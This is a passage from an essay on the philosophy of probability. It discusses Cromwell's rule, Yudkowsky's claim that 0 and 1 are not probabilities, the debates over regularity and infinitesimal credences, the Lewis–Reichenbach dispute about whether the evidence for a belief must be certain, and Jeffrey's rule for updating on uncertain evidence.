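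His second reason for the rule was that scientists need to be able to settle disagreements. If one scientist gives a hypothesis a tiny probability and another gives it a large one, enough good experiments will bring their probabilities together, but no experiment will if one of them starts at zero. He also exempted logic from the rule. For example, a long and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of π, and that result then has a probability of one.

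Cromwell's rule has two weaknesses, though neither is a reason to assign zero to real possibilities. The first is that it sets no minimum credence. Someone who gives homeopathy one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ obeys the rule, but she would need more than 300 trials like the imaginary ones above to reach even odds, so in practice she is as immovable as the man who assigned zero. To stay open to evidence, a person needs a credence large enough to be shifted by evidence that might really turn up, and the rule doesn't specify how large that is.

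The second is that nobody can assign a number to a possibility that hasn't occurred to them. The logician Haim Gaifman imagined a man called Jack who tosses a coin fifty times and concludes that the results are random. Jack then learns that a microchip inside the coin shifts the coin's weight according to a mathematical formula, and the formula correctly predicts the next fifty tosses. He should now be almost sure of the formula. But he had never thought of such a coin, so his earlier probability for the formula was zero, if he had one at all. It is wise to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but Jack still wouldn't know how much of it to give the formula once he heard about it.

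### A program that gave some sequences probability zero

The damage a zero can do is easiest to see in a computer program, because the program applies its probabilities literally. In 2013, the programmer Phil Goetz described a case involving software he had written for the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, to find genes in bacterial DNA.

DNA is a long string made from four chemical letters. In a gene, the letters work in groups of three called codons, of which 64 are possible. A bacterial gene begins with one of a few "start" codons and runs to the first "stop" codon, but most stretches that fit this description aren't genes. Goetz told them apart by using the fact that some combinations of codons are more common inside genes than outside.

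Goetz built two statistical models to find genes. He trained one on long stretches without a stop codon, which are probably genes because such stretches rarely occur by chance, and the other on the whole genome. Each model gave the probability of each codon in a candidate stretch, given the two codons before it. The program multiplied each model's probabilities along the stretch and compared the two products. This is equivalent to adding up log odds, with each codon contributing a little evidence for or against the stretch being a gene. Goetz said that the program took about a day to write and beat every other single-method program for finding genes.

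The difficulty was what to do about runs of three codons that the training data didn't contain. There are 262,144 possible runs, and almost half of them never appeared in about two million examples. Goetz tried three answers:

- Through a coding error, he first gave each unseen run a probability of roughly one in 500 billion, which was far too low.
- He then gave each one about one in four million, which was roughly right.
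- Finally he gave each one zero.

He tested all three on genomes that already had strong evidence about which stretches were genes. The first two probabilities gave nearly the same results, even though one was over 100,000 times smaller than the other. With zero, the program missed hundreds of genes per genome.

Any particular unseen run was very unlikely to turn up at a given place, but there were over 100,000 of them and a great many places. Goetz estimated that about a thousand of them each had a nearly even chance of appearing somewhere in the genes outside the training data, so some of them did appear. Each time, the program multiplied a long series of favorable probabilities by zero, which cancelled hundreds of good clues that the stretch was a gene. A probability that was too small but not zero reduced the evidence for the gene by some decibels, and the other codons could make up for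 them.

When a probability is too small to measure, zero is as made up as any other number, and unlike a small positive number, it can't be corrected by any amount of other evidence. Somebody had told Goetz that zero was the honest choice in such cases because any other number would be made up.

Goetz's program could tolerate a 100,000-fold error in a tiny probability because each stretch supplied hundreds of other clues, so the example doesn't show that the size of a tiny probability never matters. A person deciding on the strength of one or two trials doesn't have that much other evidence, and for her the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion is two more of the 30-decibel trials described above. The program also met rare runs constantly, which is why its zeros caused so much trouble so soon. Someone with a credence of exactly zero that homeopathy works may never meet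 the evidence that would expose the mistake. If homeopathy doesn't work, her only mistake is in how she would have responded to such evidence.

### The proposal to drop 0 and 1 altogether

Cromwell's rule is to avoid probabilities of zero and one. Yudkowsky went further in a 2008 essay, proposing that zero and one aren't probabilities at all, just as infinity isn't an integer. If you count upward for long enough, you will pass any given integer, but you will never reach infinity, and treating infinity as an ordinary number leads to mistakes. Five plus infinity is infinity, but it doesn't follow that infinity minus infinity is five.

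He points out that odds and log odds represent uncertainty just as well as probabilities do, since anyone can convert between them. On the probability scale, 0 and 1 look like ordinary points at the ends of a line, but on the log odds scale they are at minus infinity and plus infinity. Reaching either would take infinitely strong evidence, and several standard theorems need special exceptions for them. He therefore suggests leaving 0 and 1 out, and says he would like to be "a probability theorist who doesn't believe in absolute certainty".

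He later explained that he was asking whether people could give up infinite certainty without losing anything else, not demanding that mathematicians throw out every special case. Arithmetic keeps ordinary zero, for example, which is a special case because nobody can divide by it. The objections to the proposal are mostly about what else would be lost.

A commenter under *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* objected that the formula for odds, p / (1 − p), divides by zero when p is 1. The formula converts every probability into an ordinary number and back only if 1 has already been excluded from the probabilities, which is the point in dispute. Someone who wants to keep 1 can say that its odds are infinite and go on converting as before. One can also invent a scale that sends any chosen probability to infinity. The formula 1 / (1 − 2p) does this to 50%, but that doesn't show that 50% is not a probability.

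Yudkowsky's partial answer is that log odds aren't an arbitrary choice, because they are the scale on which evidence adds up. But this shows only that nobody can reach certainty from below by finite steps. It doesn't show that no belief has a probability of one. Physicists have a similar scale for speed, called rapidity, on which equal pushes add equal amounts and the speed of light is at infinity. No rocket can reach that speed, but light travels at it.

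**Probabilities must add up to one.** If a person's credences in rain and no rain add up to one, then her credence in "it will rain or it won't" is one. Yudkowsky knew that his proposal would conflict with this rule. He answered that a die isn't really certain to show a number from one to six, because it might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. These outcomes are possible, but they show only that the list of six was incomplete. Adding "anything else" to the list brings the total back to one. He considered adding a symbol for all the possibilities he hadn't thought of, but said that he would prefer a theory without it.

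Another commenter suggested treating one as a limit that probabilities approach, much as mathematicians calculate an area that extends to infinity without calling infinity a number. This doesn't help with the rain example, because 0.3 + 0.7 equals exactly one.

Neel Krishnaswami tried to build the theory that Yudkowsky wanted. He dropped the rule that some claim must have probability one, and kept the rules that a contradiction has probability zero, that a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, and that P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B). The result is consistent, but it keeps zero, and Bayes's theorem no longer works in it, because conditioning on evidence requires rescaling the remaining possibilities to a fixed total, which the theory no longer has. Krishnaswami thought measuring disbelief instead might recover something similar, but he didn't work it out. Losing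 Bayes's theorem is a serious drawback, since Yudkowsky preferred log odds mainly because they make the theorem simple.

Weatherson (2004) discusses theorists who also want to depart from the usual rules, by allowing low credence in both a claim and its denial when there is little evidence either way. But they object to the rules for a different reason than Yudkowsky does, and their theories don't make his proposal work.

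The probability that it is raining, supposing that it is raining, is one. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, since p(A and A) / p(A) is p(A) divided by itself. Supposing something is different from learning it. A person can suppose that it is raining while looking at a clear sky, and what would follow doesn't depend on how reliable her eyes are. One defender of Yudkowsky confused the two in replying that nobody in real life is ever simply given A, because people have only the experience of seeming to see rain, which could mislead them. Jaynes himself, the source of Yudkowsky's log odds, gave B a probability of one on the supposition that A is true and that A implies B.

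It seems perverse to be less than certain of a tautology such as "all bachelors are bachelors." A commenter argued that the only way to be wrong about this is to misunderstand the sentence, and then the doubt is about some other claim. A reply in defense of Yudkowsky's view was that someone might hallucinate that a sentence is a tautology when it isn't. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a person can safely assign a probability of zero only if she is certain that she never assigns it to anything possible, and that nobody should be certain of that.

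In a debate that followed Goetz's account of his program, someone posted a few lines of code for testing whether a number is prime, and said that after an hour spent proving it correct, the code would deserve trust at very high stakes. Another reader noticed that it classed 2 as not prime. It is a theorem that 2 is prime, but whether the code works and whether someone has checked it properly are empirical questions, so Cromwell's rule applies to both.

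A person's confidence in a theorem often rests on this kind of checking, yet the laws of probability require a credence of one in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet. They describe someone who never makes a logical mistake. A student who is 90% sure of her answer to a long sum violates these laws, but her credence is sensible. Yudkowsky was right that the standard theory handles this badly. But removing 1 from the allowed probabilities doesn't tell the student whether to be 90% or 99.99% sure, and it is hard to see how else it would help her.

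### Keeping the weaker claim

The claim worth keeping is the title of Arbital's article, that empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1. It concerns how confident people should be in claims about how the world happens to be, whereas the proposal in Yudkowsky's title concerns which numbers belong in the mathematics. Someone can accept the first without changing the mathematics, and still assign probability one to logical truths, to whatever she is supposing, and to all the possibilities together.

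The weaker claim still relies on conditionalization. Williamson can let a probability of one fall later because he doesn't accept that people must always update by conditionalizing on their current probabilities. Arbital quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who wrote, "I am not totally sure I have to be always unsure." He still accepted Cromwell's rule, because he didn't like the idea of never being able to change his mind.

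If the woman puts the odds against homeopathy at a million to one, she already obeys Cromwell's rule, and three extraordinary trials would be enough to convince her. If she insists she is exactly 100% certain it doesn't work, she has to say either that no trial could ever change her mind, or that she would change her mind after those trials by some means other than conditionalizing.

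## Whether every real possibility needs a probability above zero

Lindley limited Cromwell's rule to quantities with a finite number of possible values. Many philosophers have defended a requirement without that limit, known as regularity. As Easwaran (2014) states it in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, a rational person gives credence zero only to claims she has ruled out entirely, and so gives credence one only to claims she is certain of. If regularity is wrong, a rational person can give a claim credence one without being certain of it.

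Defenders of regularity have meant different things by "possible", as Tang explains in *Regularity Reformulated*. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, both writing in 1955, and later Rudolf Carnap counted a claim as possible if logic doesn't rule it out. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), reserved credence zero for claims "true at no worlds", those that would be false however the world had turned out. Robert Stalnaker counted as possible whatever is compatible with what a person knows. Easwaran says a claim is possible for a particular person if she isn't certain it is false. He uses this sense to reconstruct the arguments of Lewis and of Brian Skyrms, who defended regularity in 1980 partly by discussing bets that a person "can possibly lose" but can't win.

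What regularity forbids depends on which sense of possibility it uses. If only logic can rule a claim out, regularity forbids you to be certain that you exist, since your existence isn't a truth of logic. In Lewis's sense, regularity permits credence one that water is H₂O if, as many philosophers think, water couldn't have been anything else, even though chemists had to discover this by experiment and could have made a mistake. In Stalnaker's sense, anyone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE may give that claim credence one, and so may anyone who knows that homeopathic remedies don't work. Tang points out that most defenders of regularity would dislike this result, because the evidence about asteroids in 400 BCE is open to dispute.

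Easwaran's sense avoids these problems because it leaves open what a person should be certain of. It requires only that her probabilities of zero and one match her certainties. From here on, a claim counts as possible for someone if she hasn't ruled it out entirely.

### Outcomes too fine for a positive number

Suppose someone throws a dart with an infinitely sharp point at a square board, and a spectator thinks it is equally likely to land in any two regions of the same area. How confident should the spectator be that the dart will land exactly on the vertical line down the middle?

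The line lies inside a strip one tenth as wide as the board, which the dart has one chance in ten of hitting. In the same way, for every positive whole number n, the line lies inside a strip that the dart has a 1/n chance of hitting, so the probability of hitting the line can't be more than 1/n. Every positive real number is greater than 1/n for some n, so the probability must be zero. But the dart could hit the line just as easily as it could hit any other vertical line, and it has to hit one of them.

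A fair coin tossed forever raises the same problem. The probability of heads on all of the first ten tosses is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. For thirty tosses it is about one in a billion, and for n tosses it is 1/2ⁿ. An endless run of heads includes all of these shorter runs, so it can't be more probable than any of them, and its probability must again be zero. Every endless sequence of heads and tails has probability zero for the same reason, yet one of them must come up.

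Nobody is completely sure that a coin is fair. Someone who allows one chance in a million that it has two heads should give at least one chance in a million to an endless run of heads. But the possibility that the coin is both fair and will land heads forever still gets a probability of zero.

Easwaran's more realistic example concerns physical constants, such as the number that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Experiments have narrowed its value to a small range. A physicist could divide that range into a thousand intervals, or a billion, that seem about equally likely to contain the true value. Any exact value lies in just one of them, so its probability must be smaller than any fraction we can name. But the constant presumably has some exact value.

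These examples involve equally likely outcomes, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that. No one can give positive real probabilities to more than a countable number of mutually exclusive outcomes, meaning no more than can appear in a numbered list (which may be endless):

1. At most one of the outcomes can have a probability above 1/2, since two of them would add up to more than one.
2. Similarly, at most two can have a probability above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and at most n − 1 above 1/n.
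3. Every positive real number is above 1/n for some n.
4. So we can list every outcome with a positive probability by writing down any that are above 1/2, then any others above 1/3, then any others above 1/4, and so on. Each outcome appears after a finite number of steps.

Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can include every point on a line. The board has a vertical line for each point along its bottom edge, so nearly all the lines get zero credence, however the spectator distributes it. The same is true of endless sequences of tosses, because there are as many of them as points on a line.

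If the outcomes fit in an infinite list, they can all have positive probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but not equal ones. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, giving every ticket the same positive probability would make the total more than one.

Real darts are blunt and nobody can toss a coin forever, but these facts aren't enough to save regularity. Its defender would have to say that every rational person has completely ruled out perfectly sharp darts and endless coin tosses, and is certain, for example, that space isn't infinitely divisible. This seems much too strong, since it would be odd if a principle about rational belief could settle a question in physics.

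### Four arguments for regularity

Someone who accepts probability zero in the dart and coin cases has to explain what is wrong with the arguments for regularity. Easwaran sets out four of these arguments and rejects a premise of each.

One reason is that a person has to be able to learn that an improbable thing has happened.

1. A person can learn any claim that is possible for her.
2. When she learns B, she conditionalizes on it.
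3. To conditionalize on B she has to divide by p(B), which is impossible when p(B) is zero.
4. Learning something can't leave a rational person with no credences at all.
5. So a rational person doesn't give credence zero to anything that is possible for her.

Easwaran rejects the third premise. If the dart lands on the middle line, the spectator should think there is an even chance that it landed in the upper half of the board, but dividing zero by zero can't produce that credence.

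In 1955 Karl Popper proposed treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. A *Popper function* gives a value to A given B for every pair of claims, even when B has probability zero. It must satisfy p(A | B) × p(B) = p(A and B). When p(B) is positive, this gives the same answer as division. When p(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever p(A | B) is, so the spectator can set it at one half.

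The drawback is that a person's ordinary credences no longer determine all her conditional ones, so the spectator has to supply her conditional credence of one half separately. Kemeny pictured this with a ranked list of probability assignments, an idea that later writers developed. The top assignment gives the person's actual credences. If she learns something to which that assignment gave zero, she moves down to the next one that gave it a positive probability. In the dart case, the top assignment spreads her credence over the whole board, and the next might spread it along the middle line.

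Lewis's other reason was that someone who starts with credence zero in a claim will "stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. Suppose a reasonable person conditionalizes on what she learns, and p(A | B) is always p(A and B) / p(B). Then if her credence in A is zero, no evidence can give her a high credence in it. Suppose also that if A is possible for her, some evidence would give her a high credence in it. Then she doesn't give credence zero to anything that is possible for her.

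Easwaran rejects the first premise because it again relies on defining p(A | B) by division. With a Popper function, a credence can rise from zero to any value, as long as the new evidence also had a credence of zero. If the spectator learned the dart's exact distance from the left edge, her credence that it was on the middle line could go from zero to one.

If no instrument could be precise enough to show that the dart was exactly on the line, the third premise is false, because it isn't stubborn to remain unmoved by evidence that can't exist. This is a good reply, but it works only for claims that no ordinary evidence could support.

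The betting argument goes back to Shimony and Kemeny. It requires what Carnap called *strict coherence*, meaning that a person's credences should never lead her to accept a set of bets that might lose her money and couldn't win her any. Ordinary coherence requires only that she avoid sets of bets that are sure to lose her money.

1. A rational person thinks a bet on A is fair, to buy or to sell, if its price is her credence in A times the prize.
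2. A rational person never thinks a bet is fair if she might lose it and can't win it.
3. If her credence in A is zero, then by the first premise it is fair for her to give away a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. But she might lose $100 this way and can't gain anything.
4. So a rational person doesn't give credence zero to anything that is possible for her.

Easwaran doesn't like the answer that a rational person should accept this bet because she is so unlikely to lose it. He thinks the first premise is too strong. Given a person's credence, it is good for her to buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one, but the credence doesn't have to settle what she should do at exactly that price. The spectator can refuse to give the ticket away because she sees that she could lose and couldn't win. Easwaran calls the assumption that only the numbers can matter a "numerical fallacy".

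The ordinary argument for coherence still works after this change. The person who bought tickets on a claim and its denial, at $75 and $30, was certain to lose $5. If she bought only below those prices, at $74 and $29, she would still be certain to lose $3.

Easwaran suspects that the main motive for regularity is a simpler thought, that zero ought to mean impossible.

1. If a claim is possible for a person, it is more likely for her than a contradiction.
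2. If A is more likely for her than B, then p(A) is greater than p(B).
3. A contradiction has probability zero.
4. So any claim that is possible for a rational person has a probability above zero.

He rejects the second premise, since a person's opinions include more than her unconditional credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, one way he suggests comparing two claims that both have credence zero is to suppose that at least one is true and ask which is then more probable. For example, suppose that either a fair coin lands heads forever or some bachelor is married. Given that, the endless run of heads has probability one and the married bachelor has probability zero, so the endless run is more likely than the contradiction even though both have unconditional credence zero.

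Easwaran's replies seem right about the dart and the coin. If so, "100%" can mean either probability one or certainty, and the two are different. The spectator gives probability one to the dart's missing the middle line, which leaves zero probability that she is wrong. But she isn't certain that it will miss, and she would be wrong to say that it couldn't hit.

### Infinitely small credences

Lewis knew that there were too many possibilities for all of them to have positive real probabilities, so he also allowed infinitesimal probabilities. An *infinitesimal* is greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other fraction of the form 1/n. If the dart's chance of hitting the middle line is infinitesimal, it is lower than the chance of hitting any of the strips but still above zero.

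For a long time mathematicians distrusted infinitesimals, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed that they are consistent. Roughly, he took every true statement about the real numbers in a certain formal language and added statements that a new number, c, is greater than zero, less than 1/2, less than 1/3 and so on forever. Any finite selection of these statements could be true together, because some small enough real number could serve as c. A theorem of logic then guarantees a system of numbers in which all of them are true. This system, the *hyperreal numbers*, contains the real numbers, infinitely many infinitesimals such as 2c and c², and infinitely large numbers such as 1/c. The usual rules of arithmetic still hold.

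Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used hyperreals in 1969 to give every point on a line the same infinitesimal probability. The probabilities they assign to intervals and other sets that have an ordinary probability differ from it by at most an infinitesimal.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, develop a theory in which every possible outcome has a positive probability and every set of outcomes has a probability. In the lottery with a ticket for each whole number, each ticket has probability 1/α, where α is an infinitely large number measuring how many tickets there are. If we learn that the winner was ticket 1, 2 or 3, the probability that it was ticket 1 becomes (1/α) / (3/α), or one third, as it should be. They also think it is wrong for a person to be indifferent between a free ticket and no ticket. She would be indifferent if the ticket had probability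 zero of winning and she considered only expected winnings.

Infinitesimals give the stubbornness argument limited support. A person with an infinitesimal credence in a claim can't raise it to one in a thousand by learning anything that had an ordinary positive probability. She would have to learn something infinitely improbable, as would someone with a credence of zero who uses a Popper function.

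Easwaran's main objection is that infinitesimals draw distinctions that don't correspond to anything in people's beliefs. Suppose someone's credence that the dart will hit the line is c. What would make it c, as opposed to 2c or c/5? He assumes that a person's credences depend on the physical facts, that real numbers can describe all those facts, and that the dependence isn't extraordinarily complicated. A theorem about the foundations of mathematics then implies that no physical facts could give her an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary claim. (The theorem is that standard set theory can't prove that there is any way of getting from real numbers to infinitesimals unless it includes an extra principle, the axiom of choice.)

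Real-number credences are also an idealization, since nobody's credences are exact to a thousand decimal places. But we can imagine a person's credences becoming more and more precise, and no amount of added precision would make one infinitesimal. Easwaran compares ordinary idealizations to a physicist's frictionless surface, which leaves out a limitation of real surfaces, whereas infinitesimals add something that no physical person has. His argument depends on debatable assumptions about physics and the mind. He doesn't claim to have refuted regularity, and he notes that someone could treat the lower assignments on Kemeny's list as giving a kind of infinitesimal credence. He thinks that whether this would save regularity is mostly a question of terminology.

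### Williamson's endless run of heads

Williamson (2007) argued that an endless run of heads has probability zero even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss *after the first* does.

1. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the rest. The tosses are independent, so x = y/2.
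2. Each of these is an endless run of heads with the same coin at the same intervals, and the only difference is that one run starts a second later. So x = y.
3. Therefore x = x/2, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero.

The same algebra applies to hyperreals, so a defender of infinitesimals has to reject the claim that x = y.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, rejects the claim that x, the probability that every toss lands heads, equals y, the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. Only one sequence makes every toss land heads, but two make every toss after the first land heads, because the first toss can go either way. If each sequence has the infinitesimal probability c, then x is c and y is 2c. Howson adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg had shown, decades before Williamson wrote, that probabilities like these are consistent.

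Parker (2019), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, not sets of sequences, and that the first toss is irrelevant to the later run. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and an event's chance depends only on those laws and the local circumstances, then starting a second later can't change the chance of an endless run of heads. Benci and colleagues objected that x and y seem equal only because Williamson starts counting at the first toss in one calculation and at the second in the other. Parker answers that the two runs are physically alike however we count, so any accurate model should give them the same probability.

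Both sides agree that anyone who uses infinitesimals has to accept that the later run is twice as probable as the earlier one, but they disagree about how bad that is. Parker has another example that doesn't need an endless series of events. It starts with a point on a circle, then adds the point one radian further round, and so on forever. These points never coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the set by one radian moves each point to where the next one was, so the new set is the old one without its starting point. If a random point on the circle is equally likely to fall in a set and in the same set after a rotation, the missing starting point must have had probability zero. So no regular probability can stay the same under every rotation of the circle.

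Howson accepts this consequence but points out that the two sets' probabilities differ only by an infinitesimal, far less than any experiment could detect. That is true, but it is a strange defense, because he introduced infinitesimals on the grounds that the difference between zero and an infinitesimal matters. If undetectable differences are unimportant, he could have kept the ordinary probability of zero.

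Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, defend infinitesimals in another way. They argue that the physical idea of a vast number of tosses doesn't determine which mathematical model to use. One could suppose there are H tosses, where H is an infinitely large hyperreal whole number. Leaving out the first toss then gives a shorter run of H − 1 tosses, which should be twice as likely to be all heads. They also show that the usual requirements for a fair spinner, which can stop at any point on a circle, don't determine a single model, with or without infinitesimals.

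They are right that nobody knows whether anything in nature is endless in the way the whole numbers are. But Williamson stipulated a toss every second forever, and they acknowledge that a series of H tosses is a different case. If his case is possible at all, the run of heads in it still needs a probability. Easwaran's approach seems to have the fewest drawbacks. Both runs of heads have probability zero, but the later run is still more likely than the earlier one, because it happens whenever the earlier one does and in one other case. If a second coin starts a second after the first, its run of heads also has probability zero, and it need not be more or less likely than either run of the first coin.

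### Claims about medicine

The dart and coin examples need infinitely fine outcomes to force a probability down to zero. The claim that some homeopathic remedy has a specific effect isn't such an outcome. Its only alternative is that no remedy does, and the mathematics allows someone to give the two claims credences of 0.0001 and 0.9999, or any other pair that adds up to one.

A person could reasonably give zero probability to the claim that a remedy shortens colds by *exactly* one hour, to infinitely many decimal places, even though it could be true. The claim that it shortens them by between fifty and seventy minutes is broad enough to have a positive probability.

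The claim that a remedy has *no* specific effect can reasonably have a probability above zero, even though it says that the difference from placebo is exactly zero. If the remedy is so dilute that nothing distinguishes it from the placebo, there is nothing to cause a difference. That is a good reason to single out an effect of exactly zero, whereas the spectator had no reason to think the middle line more likely than its neighbors. The proof about countable outcomes allows a single point to have a high probability, as long as not too many points do. A statistician who instead spread her credence smoothly over every possible size of effect, as the spectator did over the board, would give the claim probability zero before seeing any data, and would be 100% confident that the remedy had at least some tiny effect.

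Easwaran's reply to the charge of stubbornness doesn't help someone who gives credence zero to the claim that homeopathy works. The reply depends on the evidence also having probability zero, but the result of a clinical trial has a positive probability. For such evidence, a Popper function gives the same conditional probability as the ratio formula, so the person's credence stays at zero after any number of successful trials. Regularity may fail as a rule for every possibility, but the charge of stubbornness is still a reason to follow it for ordinary medical claims.

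Even so, someone can be certain that homeopathy fails without violating regularity. In Easwaran's sense, regularity allows them credence one that it fails if they have ruled out that it works. In Stalnaker's sense, they need only know that it fails. Whether they are entitled to rule out that it works depends on their evidence.

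## Whether the evidence for a belief must itself be certain

When a Bayesian conditionalizes on an observation, the claim reporting that observation gets probability one, because the probability of any claim given itself is one. After reading about the first good trial, the doctor with the cold remedy became 29% confident that the remedy works and 100% confident that the trial had come out well. But the doctor might have misread the results, or the journal might have printed the wrong table. Someone who thinks that no empirical claim deserves probability one therefore needs a different rule for learning. C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher unrelated to David Lewis, thought that we cannot do without evidence that is itself certain.

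### "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain"

C. I. Lewis argued from 1929, and again in 1946, that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. He thought that "this claim is probable" is short for "this claim is probable, given something else". If that other claim is itself only probable, it needs support too. Lewis multiplied the probabilities along such a chain, so if each claim has probability 3/4 given the next, ten links leave a probability of about 6%. An endless chain would leave a probability of zero, so he concluded that the chain must end in something certain.

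Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, wrote to him in 1930 to disagree, and they argued about it for two decades. Reichenbach's objection was that a claim can be true even if the reason offered for it is false, so the calculation needs a second term:

p(A) = p(A | B) × p(B) + p(A | not-B) × p(not-B)

C. I. Lewis had kept only the first product. Bertrand Russell independently made the same mistake in a book published in 1948, and admitted it within weeks when Reichenbach pointed it out. Lewis wasn't persuaded. He doubted that the second product would help, and asked for a proof that an endless chain could give any value but zero, which Reichenbach had not given when he died in 1953.

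Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, give one. Suppose each claim in an endless chain has probability 3/4 if the next one is true and 3/8 if it is false. The formula then simplifies to:

p(first claim) = 3/8 + 3/8 × p(second claim)

Even if we know nothing about the second claim, the first must have a probability between 3/8 and 3/4. If we know nothing about the third claim, the second must have a probability between 3/8 and 3/4, which puts the first between about 0.52 and 0.66. With five links, the range for the first claim is 0.596 to 0.603, so it hardly matters whether the last claim is certainly true or certainly false. As the chain grows, the range narrows toward 3/5.

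A chain of claims needs a fixed starting point if each claim strictly implies the one before it, or if the links approach strict implication quickly enough, because the chain alone then doesn't determine any probability. But evidence seldom comes that close to implying an empirical claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg had made the simpler point in *Probability without certainty* (2005) that a claim with some chance of being true whether or not its ground is true has a probability above zero, however doubtful the ground. The doctor's cold remedy has about a 29% chance of working if the trial really came out well and about 10% if it didn't, so doubts about the report can't take the doctor's credence below about 10%.

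A defender of C. I. Lewis could ask whether we have to be certain of the probabilities 3/4 and 3/8. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that an endless series of probabilities about probabilities has the same mathematical form as the original chain, so it can also converge. This addresses the mathematical problem but doesn't explain how anyone arrives at such probabilities.

### Reports of how things look

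C. I. Lewis also argued, without relying on multiplication, that a set of probabilities could fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. Reichenbach had described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Lewis answered that probabilities can't support one another, and that unless some of them can stand alone "they will all fall flat".

C. I. Lewis thought that experience provided the support for empirical beliefs. *Sense, Certainty and Signaling* (Gift, 1960) sets out the distinction he relied on. Someone who says "There is a flight of granite steps before me" is committed to countless predictions about what will happen if she walks forward, reaches down or comes back tomorrow, so no number of checks can completely confirm her statement. If she says only "I see what looks like granite steps", she makes no predictions, so nothing that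 happens later can count against her. Lewis thought that statements of this second kind were certain, and that every probability rested on them.

Nelson Goodman, a former student of C. I. Lewis, disagreed with him at a symposium in December 1951, where Reichenbach also spoke. The *Philosophical Review* published all three papers in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the dispute with an example in which someone reports seeing a plane and then learns that it was Superman. Lewis would say that she has to give up her belief that she saw a plane, but can never have reason to give up her belief that there were blue and red spots in the middle of her visual field. Goodman held that she might have to revise even that belief. Suppose she judges that a spot is blue, and a moment later judges that it is purple and hasn't changed. At least one of these judgments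 is wrong, and it could be the first. Opticians repeat the question about which lens looks sharper because they assume that people make this kind of mistake.

Goodman also suggested explaining the truth of observation reports by the success of earlier predictions. C. I. Lewis objected that a lucky guess can come true as well, so whatever justifies a judgment has to be there when the person makes it. He was right about that, but a reason can be present without being infallible. An optician has good reason to believe a patient who says the left lens is sharper, but would be unwise to treat the answer as certain. The more recent paper *Can Beliefs Be Justified through Coherence Alone?* argues that beliefs can support each other only if some of them are more than slightly credible to begin with, though these need not be certain.

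Even if C. I. Lewis was right, his certainties wouldn't justify the woman who says she is 100% sure that homeopathy doesn't work. Her claim is about remedies and patients, so on his account no evidence could completely confirm it.

### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey rejected C. I. Lewis's principle and said that it was probabilities "all the way down". To make this workable he needed a rule for learning from evidence that isn't certain. Write p for a person's credences before an experience and q for her credences after it:

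q(A) = p(A | E) × q(E) + p(A | not-E) × q(not-E)

This rule has the same form as Reichenbach's formula, with the new credence in E in place of the old one. If q(E) is one, the second product is zero and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization. If there are more than two possibilities, the rule sums one product for each.

In Jeffrey's example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but it might be blue, and there is a small chance that it is violet. Suppose the observer is a shopkeeper who wants to know whether the cloth will sell tomorrow, and that violet cloth sells better than the other colors:

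| Color | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Chance of selling if it is this color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Before looking, the shopkeeper's credence that the cloth will sell is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80, which is 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.42. The chances of a sale given each color, in the last column, stay the same because the shopkeeper has learned something about the color by candlelight and nothing else about the cloth. If the candle also revealed a stain, those chances would change too, and the shopkeeper would need a list of possibilities that covered stains as well as colors.

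If the cloth looks violet in daylight the next morning, the shopkeeper can raise the credence in violet from 0.05 to 0.95 and apply the rule again. Someone who had conditionalized on "the cloth is green" would have to keep probability one for green. If the doctor is only 90% sure of having read the trial report correctly, the same rule gives a credence of 0.9 × 0.286 + 0.1 × 0.103, or about 27%, that the remedy works, instead of 29%.

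An obvious objection is that the rule doesn't explain why the shopkeeper's new credence in green should be 0.70. A shopkeeper who went to 0.99 after the same glance, or even to 1, would also be following the rule. The rule adjusts a person's other credences consistently with a change of opinion, but it doesn't determine whether the change was reasonable.

Similarly, conditionalization doesn't determine which claims a person should count as having learned. Someone who glances at the cloth and conditionalizes on "it is green" may be making a worse mistake than someone who gives that claim a probability of 0.99. With either rule, we have to judge observers by how accurately they observe, for example by checking how often the cloth they call green by candlelight turns out to be green.

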